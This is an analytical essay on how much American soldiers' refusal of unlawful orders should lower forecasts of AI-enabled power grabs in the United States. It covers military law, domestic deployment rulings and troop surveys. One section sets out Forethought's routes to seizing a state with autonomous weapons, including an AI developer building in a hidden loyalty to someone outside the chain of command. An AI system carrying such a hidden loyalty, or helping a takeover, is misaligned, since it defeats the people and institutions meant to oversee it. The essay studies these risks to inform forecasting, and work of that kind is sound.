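# How much weight AI power concentration forecasts should place on US military refusal

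## Power-grab forecasts and what military refusal means

Power concentration happens when a person or a small group gains control of the state that elections, courts and legislatures can no longer check or reverse. Some AI risk researchers now try to estimate how likely it is that advanced AI will help someone do this in the United States. The usual objection to a high estimate is that anyone attempting it would have to order American troops to lock up legislators or clear crowds by force, and the troops would refuse. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% may agree that troops would refuse and still not know whether to lower the estimate to 8%, to 5%, or to almost nothing.

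### What the forecasts estimate

The 10% comes from a podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, in which Filan asked Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought, how likely he thought an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10%, called the figure "very made up", and gave no date.

His reasoning matters more than the figure. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would build superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than human experts), and that the government could gain a lot of control over those systems if it tried. He was less sure that someone in power, such as the head of an AI company, would decide to do something egregious, and that the scheme would then work technically. He gave each of these two steps about 40%, which multiplies to 16%, and considered that roughly the same as 10%. He then wondered whether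 the total should be higher, since either a company or the president might make the attempt.

Human soldiers appear in neither step. Earlier in the interview, Davidson conceded that American service members strongly oppose breaking the law and that a president would find it very hard to get their active help. He worries about machines replacing them. A critic who lowers Davidson's 10% estimate because soldiers are loyal may therefore be subtracting the risk of soldiers helping, which the estimate never included.

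Forecasters who start from the historical base rate of successful power grabs in democracies have a related problem, because that rate already reflects whatever effect refusal had. Soldiers stopped some attempts, and other leaders never tried because they expected soldiers to stop them. Lists of coups don't include this deterrence, though it may be the larger effect. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a similar point about safeguards in general, that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity.

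Forecasters also differ about which event they are forecasting. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Under that definition, even a successful seizure of the US government would be only a step on the way. The analysis also names two drivers besides power grabs: wealth so concentrated that its owners can bypass institutions, and interference with the public's ability to understand what is going on. Soldiers can do little about either, so the more a forecast depends on these two drivers, the less military refusal can lower it.

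### Three routes to control of the state

In a self-coup, a sitting leader suddenly and unlawfully seizes powers that belong to other branches of government. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024), which introduces a global database of self-coups, distinguishes them from ordinary coups, in which other members of the elite try to topple the leader. The Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* recounts a recent case in Tunisia. In July 2021 the elected president, Kais Saied, froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and soldiers kept the speaker out of the parliament building. Saied later rewrote the constitution to enlarge his powers.

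Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze argue that the storming of the Capitol in January 2021 was an attempted self-coup by President Trump. Trump rejects this and maintains that he was contesting a fraudulent election and had told his supporters to protest peacefully.

A gradual takeover has no such day, because the leader removes checks step by step, mostly by legal or semi-legal means such as installing friendly judges, securing a loyal majority in the legislature and passing laws that move decisions into the executive. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. He also cites Hungary, and he told Filan that many commentators see the same process in the United States. The Trump administration says its measures return control of the executive branch to the president whom voters elected to run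 it.

Davidson uses one term, "executive coup", for both sudden and gradual seizures. Forecasters do better to separate them, because a leader usually needs armed men to close parliament overnight but may not need them to pack the courts over eight years. The two can still be combined, as Goldsmith acknowledges. For example, a leader may weaken the courts for years and then complete the seizure by decree.

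Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* found that since the Cold War executive coups had declined while step-by-step accumulation of executive power, which she calls "executive aggrandizement", had increased. She also judged this newer kind of backsliding easier to reverse, so a fair number of gradual takeovers stop short of full power concentration.

The third route is a seizure by automated forces. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Forethought describes four ways in which someone could take control of a state with such weapons:

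- The military could build them to obey one person, such as the president, even against the law.
- An AI developer could give them a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command.
- An attacker with superior cyber capabilities could hack them.
- A company or an official could build a private force quickly and in secret.

The first three require the armed forces to have fielded such systems widely, and all four require AI far more capable than anything that existed at the time of writing in April 2025. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could use this route. No soldier need receive an order at the decisive moment, so any refusal has to come earlier, from the people who approve, build and install the systems.

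### Refusal and its forms

Military refusal means that service members decline to carry out an order, openly or by delay, evasion or resignation, so that the order fails or loses much of its effect. In open refusal, the plainest form, a commander tells a superior that the unit will not carry out the order. The commander then risks a court-martial, where the outcome depends largely on whether the order was lawful, but other units also learn that someone has refused.

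Delay is safer and quieter than open refusal. Officers can say that the trucks are not ready or that the plan needs another day. This can ruin an attempt that depends on speed, since a president who wants a legislature shut before it votes gains nothing from troops who arrive after the vote. But officers at other bases may not notice the delay and may conclude that everyone else is complying. Soldiers can also evade an order by turning up and then letting people through the cordon.

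An officer can also ask for clarification, such as which law authorises the order, whether the secretary will put it in writing, and under what rules the troops may use force. These are ordinary staff questions, and asking them is not disobedience. They take up the superior's time and oblige someone to sign. If the superior signs, the officer has to choose between obeying and one of the riskier forms of refusal.

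When someone resigns rather than carry out an order, the order still stands. In a civilian example from October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused and left office, and the third official in line dismissed the prosecutor the same evening. The departures did Nixon lasting political damage but did not stop the dismissal. In the military, resignation is mainly an option for officers, because enlisted troops must normally serve out their contracts.

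Officers who stage a military coup take power for themselves or hand it to someone they prefer, whereas officers who refuse an order leave power where the constitution put it. The distinction is less clear if a general goes beyond keeping his own troops in barracks and sends them to block units that obeyed the president. The distinction matters for forecasting because, in Davidson's summary, mature democracies have been robust to military coups but, recently, much less robust to takeovers by their own executives. Evidence that American generals do not overthrow presidents therefore helps little in predicting whether they would stop a president from seizing power.

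### Who gives the orders

The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief. The president gives orders for operations to the secretary of defense, whom the administration has also called the secretary of war since September 2025. The secretary passes them to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct all forces in a region or for a function such as cyber operations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, advises the president and the secretary but commands no combat forces.

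Active-duty troops serve full time and always answer to that chain. Each state has its own National Guard, made up mostly of part-time troops and normally commanded by the governor. The president can call Guard troops into federal service, and the governor then loses command. In a third arrangement, the federal government pays for a mission while the governor stays in command. The District of Columbia has no governor, and its Guard answers to the president.

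While National Guard troops are under state command, a governor can decline to send them, so individual soldiers don't have to decide whether to refuse. Once the president federalises them, that decision falls to the Guard's own officers and troops, as it does in the active-duty forces.

### Why people disagree about the check

The argument that refusal is decisive starts from the number of people needed to take and hold power by force. People must hold the legislature, detain opponents, guard the broadcasters and stay in the streets for weeks, and any of them can refuse. David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his own guards by their opinion. Forethought agrees that even dictators rely on others today, and that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. It also argues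 that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so anyone invited to join a plot has reason to think that few others will. Rulers still depend on others after they take power. Davidson mentioned a military regime in Ghana that faced such wide dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

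Doubters accept most of this but argue that the check is fragile. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson explained to Filan how this works by citing Naunihal Singh, a scholar of coups, who argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. If a tenth of the army takes the key buildings and announces victory, the rest may accept it even though most of them dislike it, because nobody knows what the others think. On this account, a coup could succeed even if most soldiers decline to help, since the plotters may need only their inaction.

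That evidence is limited because coups cluster in countries without robust democracies, as Davidson says, and a few battalions in Washington would face courts, fifty state governments and a public with very different expectations. But these differences don't imply that armies reliably stay out when the leader is the one breaking the rules. The Belfer Center warns that treating self-coups and military coups as wholly distinct can hide the military's role in some self-coups.

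Doubters also argue that leaders can bypass military refusal and that it comes late. A gradual takeover may proceed for years through statutes, appointments and budgets, which soldiers have no standing to refuse, and automated forces would remove the need for soldiers' cooperation. By the time a president gives an order that troops would find shocking, loyal judges may already have called it lawful. In Davidson's own scenario, too, the president ignores one limit after another, and the question of who would clear a protest arises only near the end.

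So the two sides disagree more about how many cooperative people a power grab needs, and when it needs them, than about the character of American soldiers. If it needs tens of thousands in its first week, refusal is a formidable obstacle. If it needs two thousand, or needs people only after the courts have given way, soldiers with the same convictions may never get a useful chance to act on them.

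### What has to hold for refusal to work

For refusal alone to stop a power grab, all of the following must be true:

1. Service members must recognise that the order is unlawful, at the time, with the information they have.
2. Enough of those who recognise it must be willing to refuse, despite the risk to their careers and liberty.
3. Their refusals must add up. Scattered individuals have to become whole units, or a few people in posts that the plan cannot do without.
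4. The leader must be unable to replace them with more compliant officers, other units or other armed agencies.
5. The leader must be unable to replace them with machines.
6. The attempt must depend on an unlawful order to soldiers in the first place, and that order must come before the leader's hold on power is secure.

These conditions are not independent. A president who dismisses senior officers and military lawyers directly weakens the fourth. The dismissals also weaken the first and third, because junior troops look to those people to learn whether an order is lawful and whether anyone else objects. One early, public refusal by a respected commander can strengthen several conditions at once.

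If the list fails, other obstacles also remain. Courts, state governments, strikes or an election may defeat a president whom the army obeys, and military refusal that doesn't stop an attempt can still delay it long enough for one of them to stop it.

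## How service members decide that an order is unlawful

Under American military law, service members can easily recognise that an order to commit an atrocity is unlawful, but most other unlawful orders are difficult to identify. They may have to decide within hours whether to obey, whereas judges took days, and in one case more than a year, to rule on the recent deployments inside the United States.

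### From the order to the court-martial

Under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal criminal law of the armed forces, service members commit a crime if they wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. Article 92 makes it a crime to fail to obey a lawful general order or regulation, or any other lawful order that the service member knew about and had a duty to obey. Both articles apply only to lawful orders, so someone who refuses an unlawful one commits neither crime.

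But neither article defines "lawful". In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026), a law professor and former Army lawyer, found no exact definition of an unlawful order in the Code, the services' regulations or the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials. Under the Manual, a court may instead infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own peril. The inference doesn't cover a "patently illegal order", such as an order to commit a crime. Lawyers also call such an order manifestly unlawful, because its illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary sense.

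Suppose a captain receives an order to take her company into a city where people are protesting. She starts by presuming that the order is lawful. Under the Manual, she can ask whether her superior had authority to give it, whether it relates to military duty and whether it violates her own legal rights. Military duty includes anything reasonably necessary for a mission, so almost any deployment relates to it. Under the guidance that military judges use at trial, an order is also illegal if its sole purpose is to serve a private end. But a president who wants to intimidate voters can usually name a public purpose, such as protecting a federal building, and the captain has no way of knowing his real one.

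Army doctrine advises a soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful to ask whoever issued it for clarification and, if the question is complex, to consult a military lawyer (a judge advocate). If there is no time for that, she has to rely on her own judgement. A lawyer's opinion that the order is illegal gives her strong grounds for refusing, but if the lawyer says it is legal, she can refuse only by trusting her own reading of the law over an expert's.

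A service member who refuses an order she believes is unlawful may face prosecution by the chain of command that gave it. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, therefore proposes in its *Fact Sheet* that Congress take such cases out of the chain of command, as it has done for sexual assault. At a court-martial she can argue that the order was illegal, and the military judge decides the point as a question of law. If the judge finds the order lawful, her honest belief that it was unlawful will generally fail as a defence.

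If a service member obeys an order that turns out to have been criminal, she can plead that she was following orders. That defence fails only if she knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. So when an order is doubtful, the law protects her if she wrongly obeys but not if she wrongly refuses. If she is 70% sure that an order is unlawful, her risk of conviction is still roughly 30% if she refuses and the case goes to trial. Her legal risk from obeying is much smaller.

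### The duty to disobey and its limits

US Army doctrine includes a duty to disobey unlawful orders, and immoral ones too. Officers swear to support the Constitution, and their oath, unlike the enlisted oath, includes no promise to obey the president. The retired general Mark Hertling, whom Maurer quotes, thinks this omission is deliberate and that officers must refuse unlawful orders.

The Uniform Code of Military Justice contains no offence of failing to disobey an unlawful order, so soldiers who carry one out face prosecution only if the act they committed was itself a crime. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which the Project On Government Oversight quotes, does contain an explicit duty to refuse, but it covers clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. An order to keep legislators out of a state capitol would break other laws, so it isn't clear that the duty applies.

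Maurer wants Congress to close these gaps. Under his definition, an order would be unlawful if it:

- directs a crime or a breach of federal law, state law or a treaty;
- conflicts with the legal rights of the person who receives it;
- exceeds the authority of the person who gives it;
- is contrary to the Constitution; or
- isn't clear, specific and narrowly drawn to achieve a valid military purpose.

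Maurer would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly issue or pass on an unlawful order, and would count failure to disobey one as dereliction of duty. His proposals keep the presumption of lawfulness, but subordinates could no longer presume an order lawful solely because of the superior's rank, the routine nature of the task or their trust in the person giving the order. He thinks those three things do the most to stop soldiers from questioning an order, though he bases this on experience rather than on any study.

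The military justice expert Gene Fidell argued in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be, because every judge advocate trains on the question and soldiers with serious doubts can ask one. Fidell has a point, since a soldier who learns that orders must not violate the Constitution still has to work out whether a particular deployment does. Maurer's proposals would probably do more by changing the incentives than by clarifying the law, because obeying a doubtful order would no longer be so much safer than refusing it. Maurer doesn't expect President Trump to sign them, so a forecast for the next few years should assume the present rules.

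### When troops may act inside the United States

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. The Act doesn't apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command, even when the federal government pays for their mission.

The broadest exception is the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to use troops in three situations:

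- A state asks for help against an insurrection.
- Unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
- An insurrection, domestic violence or a conspiracy either deprives people of constitutional rights that their state cannot or will not protect, or obstructs federal law.

Under the Insurrection Act, the president must first issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. *The Military and Elections, Part II* (Orpett, Roberts and Voss, 2026) points out that the wording of the second provision lets the president judge whether the conditions exist. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1964 that the Act was a last resort for when local law enforcement had broken down, but that limit is their interpretation and is not in the text. Experts at a June 2026 session, summarised by Brookings in *Domestic Deployments After Trump v. Illinois*,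 thought judges might hesitate to second-guess a president who invoked the Act.

Presidents have used the Insurrection Act for purposes that most Americans now admire, as when Eisenhower enforced school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. Soldiers who learn that the president has invoked it therefore have little reason to assume that something is wrong.

A deployment can be lawful on its face and still serve an unlawful end. A president whose party has lost an election could proclaim that riots in three cities are obstructing federal law, then send troops who also take over the offices where officials are counting votes. One company might receive an order to guard a building, another to enforce a curfew and a third to escort a truck. Any of these orders could be lawful in a real emergency. Only the planners, or someone who could see all the orders together, would know that the operation's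 purpose is to stop the count.

### The deployment rulings

In June 2025 protests against immigration raids broke out in Los Angeles. President Trump said that violence there justified sending troops to protect federal officers and property, and he took command of thousands of California National Guard troops over the governor's objection. He used a statute on calling up the Guard rather than the Insurrection Act. The statute applies to invasion, rebellion or cases where the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Further deployments followed. States United's *Backgrounder*, a timeline by an advocacy group whose clients opposed the Washington deployment in court, gives most of the dates below.

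| Place | Order | First ruling against it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 7 June 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Appeals judges let the deployment continue; troops left on 15 December |
| Washington, D.C. | 11 August 2025 | 20 November 2025 | Appeals judges paused the ruling on 17 December; troops stayed |
| Memphis | 15 September 2025, with the governor's support | 17 November 2025 | The governor's appeal suspended the ruling; troops stayed |
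| Portland | 28 September 2025 | 4 October 2025 | Courts let the president keep command for a time but barred deployment |
| Chicago | 4 October 2025 | 9 October 2025 | The Supreme Court left the block in place on 23 December |

In every case the first ruling came after the order, and in most cases troops were already in place. Texas Guard members reached a Chicago-area base two days before the judge ruled. Still, judges in Portland and Chicago acted within a week and kept federalised troops off the streets, so courts are sometimes fast enough.

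The Supreme Court's December 2025 decision in *Trump v. Illinois* was interim. The majority held that the Guard statute didn't apply unless the regular military could lawfully execute the laws in Illinois, and that the government had identified no authority for it to do so. According to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025), a White House spokeswoman replied that the president had activated the Guard to protect federal officers and property and that nothing in the ruling detracted from that agenda. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome, noted that the president might still be able to use regular troops or the Insurrection Act.

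The Los Angeles case took far longer. On 23 October 2026 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that the president had taken command of the California Guard unlawfully. The same three had allowed the deployment to go ahead in June 2025, according to *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Their final ruling came sixteen months after the troops deployed and ten months after they left. The dissenting judge thought the court shouldn't have ruled because the administration had wanted to drop its appeal, according to *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* (FOX LA).

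Washington's case over the National Guard deployment was still undecided when appeals judges heard it on 14 October 2026. Nearly 3,000 troops remained in the capital, and the administration had extended the deployment through January 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump’s DC National Guard deployment* (2026). The administration says the troops have helped reduce crime, while the city's lawyers say the troops are illegally doing police work.

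A soldier in Los Angeles who wanted to obey the law would have had to keep up with court rulings almost daily. On 2 September 2025 a district judge ruled that the troops there had broken the Posse Comitatus Act. His list of forbidden tasks included arrests, searches, security patrols, traffic control and crowd control. Two days later, appeals judges paused the ruling. A soldier who refused to join a patrol on 3 September could have cited the ruling, but by 5 September a commander could have answered that a higher court had suspended it. The judges in these lawsuits, which states and cities brought, did not decide whether an individual soldier could refuse an order.

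### The November 2025 video

On 18 November 2025, while several of these cases were in court, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds posted a video addressed to the troops. They were Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Maggie Goodlander, Chris Deluzio and Chrissy Houlahan. Kelly, a retired Navy captain, told service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The speakers gave no examples of such orders.

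Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". His press secretary later said he didn't mean it. The federal prosecutor in Washington opened a criminal investigation of the six, which ended in February 2026 when grand jurors declined to indict them, according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede*.

Separately, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January 2026 and began proceedings that could have cut his retirement rank and pay. Kelly sued a week later. The government's lawyers argued that retired officers still belong to the armed forces and that Kelly's statements as a whole showed an intent to encourage disobedience of lawful orders. They relied on a 1974 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers not to fight in Vietnam. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment,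 finding that it probably violated Kelly's right to free speech.

In May, two of the three appeals judges appeared unconvinced by the government's case, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). In mid-September, RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026) described the appeal as pending and Leon's order as still in force.

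Both sides accepted that troops needn't follow illegal orders. The government's lawyer agreed that instructors at the service academies may teach this, according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members*. The video may have made the rule better known, but the response to it showed serving officers what they might risk by repeating the rule in public. Kelly's victory offers them little protection, because Leon's reasoning depended on Kelly being retired.

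### Two orders during an election

Suppose a commander orders soldiers to fire on peaceful people who are waiting to vote. The order isn't presumed lawful, because it directs them to commit murder. Soldiers who obey can't defend themselves by saying they were following orders, since any ordinary person would know, without asking a lawyer, that the order was unlawful. The soldiers therefore have both legal and moral reasons to refuse.

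Now suppose that the president declares an emergency, says that armed groups plan to attack the vote count, and orders troops to "secure" the warehouses where counties store ballots. The captain whose company receives this order finds arguments on both sides:

- A declared emergency does not by itself lift the Posse Comitatus Act. But the president may also have invoked the Insurrection Act, or his lawyers may argue that guarding a warehouse is not law enforcement.
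- Federal law makes it a crime, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, to bring troops to a place where an election is being held. There is an exception for repelling "armed enemies of the United States", and the decision on whether such enemies exist appears to be the president's alone, as Maurer notes in *Rules of Engagement When the Troops Appear at Polling Sites* (2026). A warehouse may not count as a place where an election is being held, either.
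- Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1968 that this ban doesn't limit the Insurrection Act. Orpett and colleagues think that they misread its history. Congress had removed an exception for keeping the peace at the polls in 1909, and the 1968 opinion doesn't mention it.
- A Pentagon directive forbids operations at polling places, which gives a military lawyer something firm to cite. But the secretary of defense can change Pentagon policy.

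Guarding voters with soldiers has sometimes protected democracy, so history doesn't settle for a service member whether an order to do it is unlawful. In 1875 the governor of Mississippi asked President Grant for troops because white paramilitaries were using murder to keep Black men from voting. Grant had the legal authority to send them and had acted twice before in similar circumstances, as Villanueva (2026) recounts in *American Troops at the Polls*.

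The captain will probably obey, or at most ask questions and delay. The order may become plainly unlawful only later, for instance when she learns that her troops must turn away the county's election officials or load the ballots onto a truck. She may refuse then, but her company will already control the building and the president will have gained at least some of what he wanted.

### Whether only plain illegality triggers refusal

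The strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific support the view that troops will refuse only manifestly unlawful orders and carry out all others. US forces carried out at least 35 of these strikes in 2025 against people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs. The administration says that it follows the law of armed conflict, but Maurer reports that most expert commentators consider the strikes illegal. He points out that a drone operator would find nothing in the Manual that marks the order as unlawful.

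Service members may obey even a clearly illegal order. In November 2025 CNN and the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had ordered forces to kill everyone aboard the first boat, and that a second missile had killed two survivors. Hegseth disputed the report. The Law of War Manual lists firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal act, so if the survivors were defenceless, the people who launched the second missile obeyed an order they should have refused.

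On the other hand, the commander of US forces in Latin America, who had expressed reservations about the strikes, retired early, and the strikes continued without him. If they were his reason for retiring, he gave up his command over an order that wasn't manifestly unlawful.

A court ruling can remove doubt about whether an order is lawful. Soldiers can't plead obedience if they knew that an order was unlawful, so their legal risk changes once a judge has forbidden a task and a commander or military lawyer has told them about the ruling. In Portland, the administration responded to the first ruling by sending Guard troops from other states, and the judge barred those as well the next day. An officer who was then ordered to patrol the city would have had a simple reason to refuse. A president who told troops to defy such a ruling would be giving an order much closer to the manifestly unlawful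 kind. That situation didn't arise, because the administration kept to the limits that remained in force. It withdrew the last federalised troops from Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland in January 2026, according to American Oversight, a group critical of the deployments.

Rulings and legal advice can also make a doubtful order look lawful. When the appeals judges let the Los Angeles deployment continue in June 2025, they weakened the case of any soldier who thought it illegal. Advice from military lawyers can have the same effect, and the administration dismissed the Army's and Air Force's most senior lawyers in February 2025. From outside the military, *Boots Off Ballots* (Herman and Ombres, 2026) urges soldiers to treat any domestic deployment order around an election as suspect. That advice is nearly the opposite of the legal presumption that orders are lawful, and following it wouldn't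 protect a soldier at trial.

The speed of an attempt therefore affects how easily service members can recognize unlawful orders. A self-coup gives judges and lawyers very little time, but it may require orders to use force against legislators or crowds, and soldiers can judge for themselves whether such orders are lawful. In a gradual takeover, courts have months to rule on each deployment, but the individual orders are easier to defend, and a president who loses one case can invoke another statute.

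## How willing American troops are to refuse

A soldier who refuses a doubtful order takes a bigger legal risk than one who obeys it, so refusal depends heavily on how much individual service members will risk. Researchers have surveyed American troops about this, and several disputed missions since 2020 also show what troops and their commanders did in practice.

### The Human Security Lab survey

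Between 13 and 30 June 2025, while National Guard troops and Marines were on the streets of Los Angeles, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty service members about unlawful orders. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who directs the lab, and Santoso reported in *Just follow orders or obey the law?* that only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment.

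The remaining 80% is presumably the source of the Air Force Times headline *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). The figure shows that most troops know the duty exists and can describe an order it would cover, but not how many would refuse such an order.

The lab asked respondents to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About 25% described orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and another 8% described immoral ones. Just over 40% gave specific examples, most often harming civilians, which 26% of the whole sample mentioned unprompted. More respondents appealed to international law than to US law. One wrote that Trump would issue illegal orders, and another that new laws would allow them. These respondents had noticed the problem a gradual takeover poses, since the leader changes the law before giving the order.

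The lab also asked which acts were so obviously unlawful that respondents would have no choice but to disobey. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) listed the shares:

| Act | Share calling it obviously unlawful |
|---|---|
| Shooting unarmed civilians | 45% |
| Starving a civilian population | 43% |
| Detaining people in inhumane conditions | 38% |
| Torturing prisoners | 37% |
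| Firebombing a city | 35% |
| Detaining people indefinitely | 35% |
| Deporting people by force to a third country | 34% |
| Deporting people by force without due process | 27% |

Fewer than half chose shooting unarmed civilians, the textbook example of a manifestly unlawful order. The other 55% would not necessarily shoot, since people who pick items from a list often stop after a few, and some respondents may have pictured a battlefield where it is hard to tell who is a civilian. Even so, the share is lower than we would expect if practically every soldier would recognise such an order and refuse it.

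None of these eight acts is a step toward seizing power, such as closing a legislature or taking ballots from election officials. The act closest to a current dispute in American politics, deportation without due process, came last.

Carpenter and Santoso also varied when they asked troops whether they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Of the troops who answered this question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. In a separate test, troops whom the lab reminded that shooting civilians violates international law were 8 percentage points more likely to say they would disobey. If the lab split its sample evenly, the 13-point gap on the nuclear question is too large to attribute to chance, while the 8-point gap is only a little larger than chance might produce.

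This is somewhat encouraging for a forecaster, because a few minutes' thought about the duty to disobey changed about one answer in eight, though more than half still said they would drop the bomb. Instructors, military lawyers or a public statement might have a similar effect before a real order arrives. But a commander can push soldiers the other way by telling them that lawyers have approved the mission, and in a real operation soldiers usually hear from their commander last.

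The same lab got a different answer to nearly the same question in another survey that month. It and the polling company YouGov asked 750 veterans and active-duty personnel to imagine being ordered to take part in a nuclear attack on a city. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority*, 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse, and 14% chose "other". Some in the last group said their decision would depend on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons first, or on whether they trusted the president's motives.

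The share of troops willing to obey ranged from 44% to 69%, depending on who answered, what they had just been thinking about and which answers they could choose. The share willing to refuse ranged from 31% or less to 44%. Many troops seem to have no settled view on even an extreme order.

Those who would refuse also told the lab they would do so in different ways. Some would confront their superiors. Others would ask questions, create diversions, leave without permission or, as one put it, become "violently ill". A soldier who falls ill avoids taking part, but his unit can still carry out the order.

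### Orders from an anti-democratic president

*Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership* (Oberfield 2026) describes the experiment closest to the question of power concentration. Zach Oberfield, a political scientist at Haverford College, studied how US service members responded to a president who was subverting democracy, and whether messages from other leaders changed their response. Some respondents remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying the president.

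Oberfield then compared the effects of two pro-democracy messages. Respondents became more willing to disobey unlawful orders when the message came from a bipartisan Congress, but their views didn't change when it came from military leaders. Answers also varied with respondents' social and demographic characteristics, but this analysis was exploratory. He hadn't predicted these patterns, and such patterns often fail to reappear in new samples.

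The result for military leaders is surprising, because a general would seem to be the person soldiers trust most on a question about orders. There are several possible explanations:

- Soldiers expect generals to praise the Constitution, so they learn little when one does. A statement from both parties in Congress tells them that some of the president's own allies have turned against him, which is costly for those allies and therefore informative.
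- American troops learn that the military stays out of politics, and some may think that a general who comments on a president's conduct is breaking that rule.
- Congress writes the laws that govern the armed forces, so its members can speak about what is lawful with an authority that generals lack.
- The message from military leaders may have had a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect.

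An experiment in which only one party in Congress objected would help distinguish the first explanation from the third, which matters for forecasting. If soldiers respond to Congress because of its legal authority, a majority of one party may be enough. If they respond because the president's allies have turned against him, the message will be missing when he keeps his party's support, which is also when he is most likely to succeed. The November 2025 video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders came from six Democrats, so it was not the kind of message that worked in Oberfield's experiment.

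His result also doesn't show that generals are powerless, because making a statement in favour of democracy is much weaker than declining an order and keeping troops in barracks.

Public opinion also suggests that partisanship matters. In late November 2025, YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025) asked 1,108 American adults what service members should do if a particular president gave them an order they believed was illegal. If the order came from Trump, 55% said service members should not follow it, including 81% of Democrats but only 27% of Republicans. If it came from Joe Biden, 69% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said the same.

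Civilians risk nothing by saying this, and they haven't had the training that troops have. But if service members share even part of this tendency, refusal will be less common among a president's supporters, and the average across the force will overstate the resistance a popular president would meet.

### Why answers may not predict conduct

In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter wrote that whether troops would actually disobey unlawful orders is "a murkier question" than whether they recognise their duty to do so.

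People are poor judges of how they will behave under authority. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked various groups to predict how many volunteers would obey an experimenter who told them to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The groups thought almost nobody would continue to the highest level, but in his best-known version of the experiment 26 of 40 volunteers did. Those volunteers could have left without penalty, whereas soldiers who refuse orders may face a court-martial and the contempt of people they live with.

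Surveys can also underestimate refusal. Soldiers may say they would obey because the military has taught them to admire obedience, then refuse when they see the people in front of them. Surveys therefore don't give a reliable upper or lower limit on refusal.

Non-response adds to the uncertainty. Troops choose whether to answer a university's questions, and those who do may be more interested in the law, or more worried about their orders, than those who don't. If one in ten of the troops contacted responded, and 40% of them would refuse an order but only 25% of the rest would, the survey would report 40% when the true figure for the whole group was 26.5%. Surveying more people in the same way would not remove the error.

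Hypothetical orders are also clearer than real ones. Survey respondents asked about shooting unarmed civilians already know that the people are civilians and unarmed. Troops in a crowd at night have to work this out for themselves, perhaps after an officer has told them that some of the crowd have guns. A survey question about seizing ballots would probably have to state that the seizure was illegal, which the captain at the warehouse doesn't know.

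### June 2020

On 1 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump said he would send the military into American cities if governors didn't stop the riots and looting. Mark Esper, secretary of defense at the time, wrote in his 2022 memoir that Trump privately wanted 10,000 active-duty troops in Washington and asked whether soldiers could shoot protesters in the legs. Trump denies asking that.

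Esper and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued against using active-duty troops. On 2 June Milley reminded the service chiefs in a memo that every member of the armed forces swears to support the Constitution, including the rights to free speech and peaceful assembly. The next day Esper publicly opposed invoking the Insurrection Act. Active-duty units waited at bases outside Washington and never deployed into the city, although thousands of National Guard troops did. Trump dismissed Esper that November.

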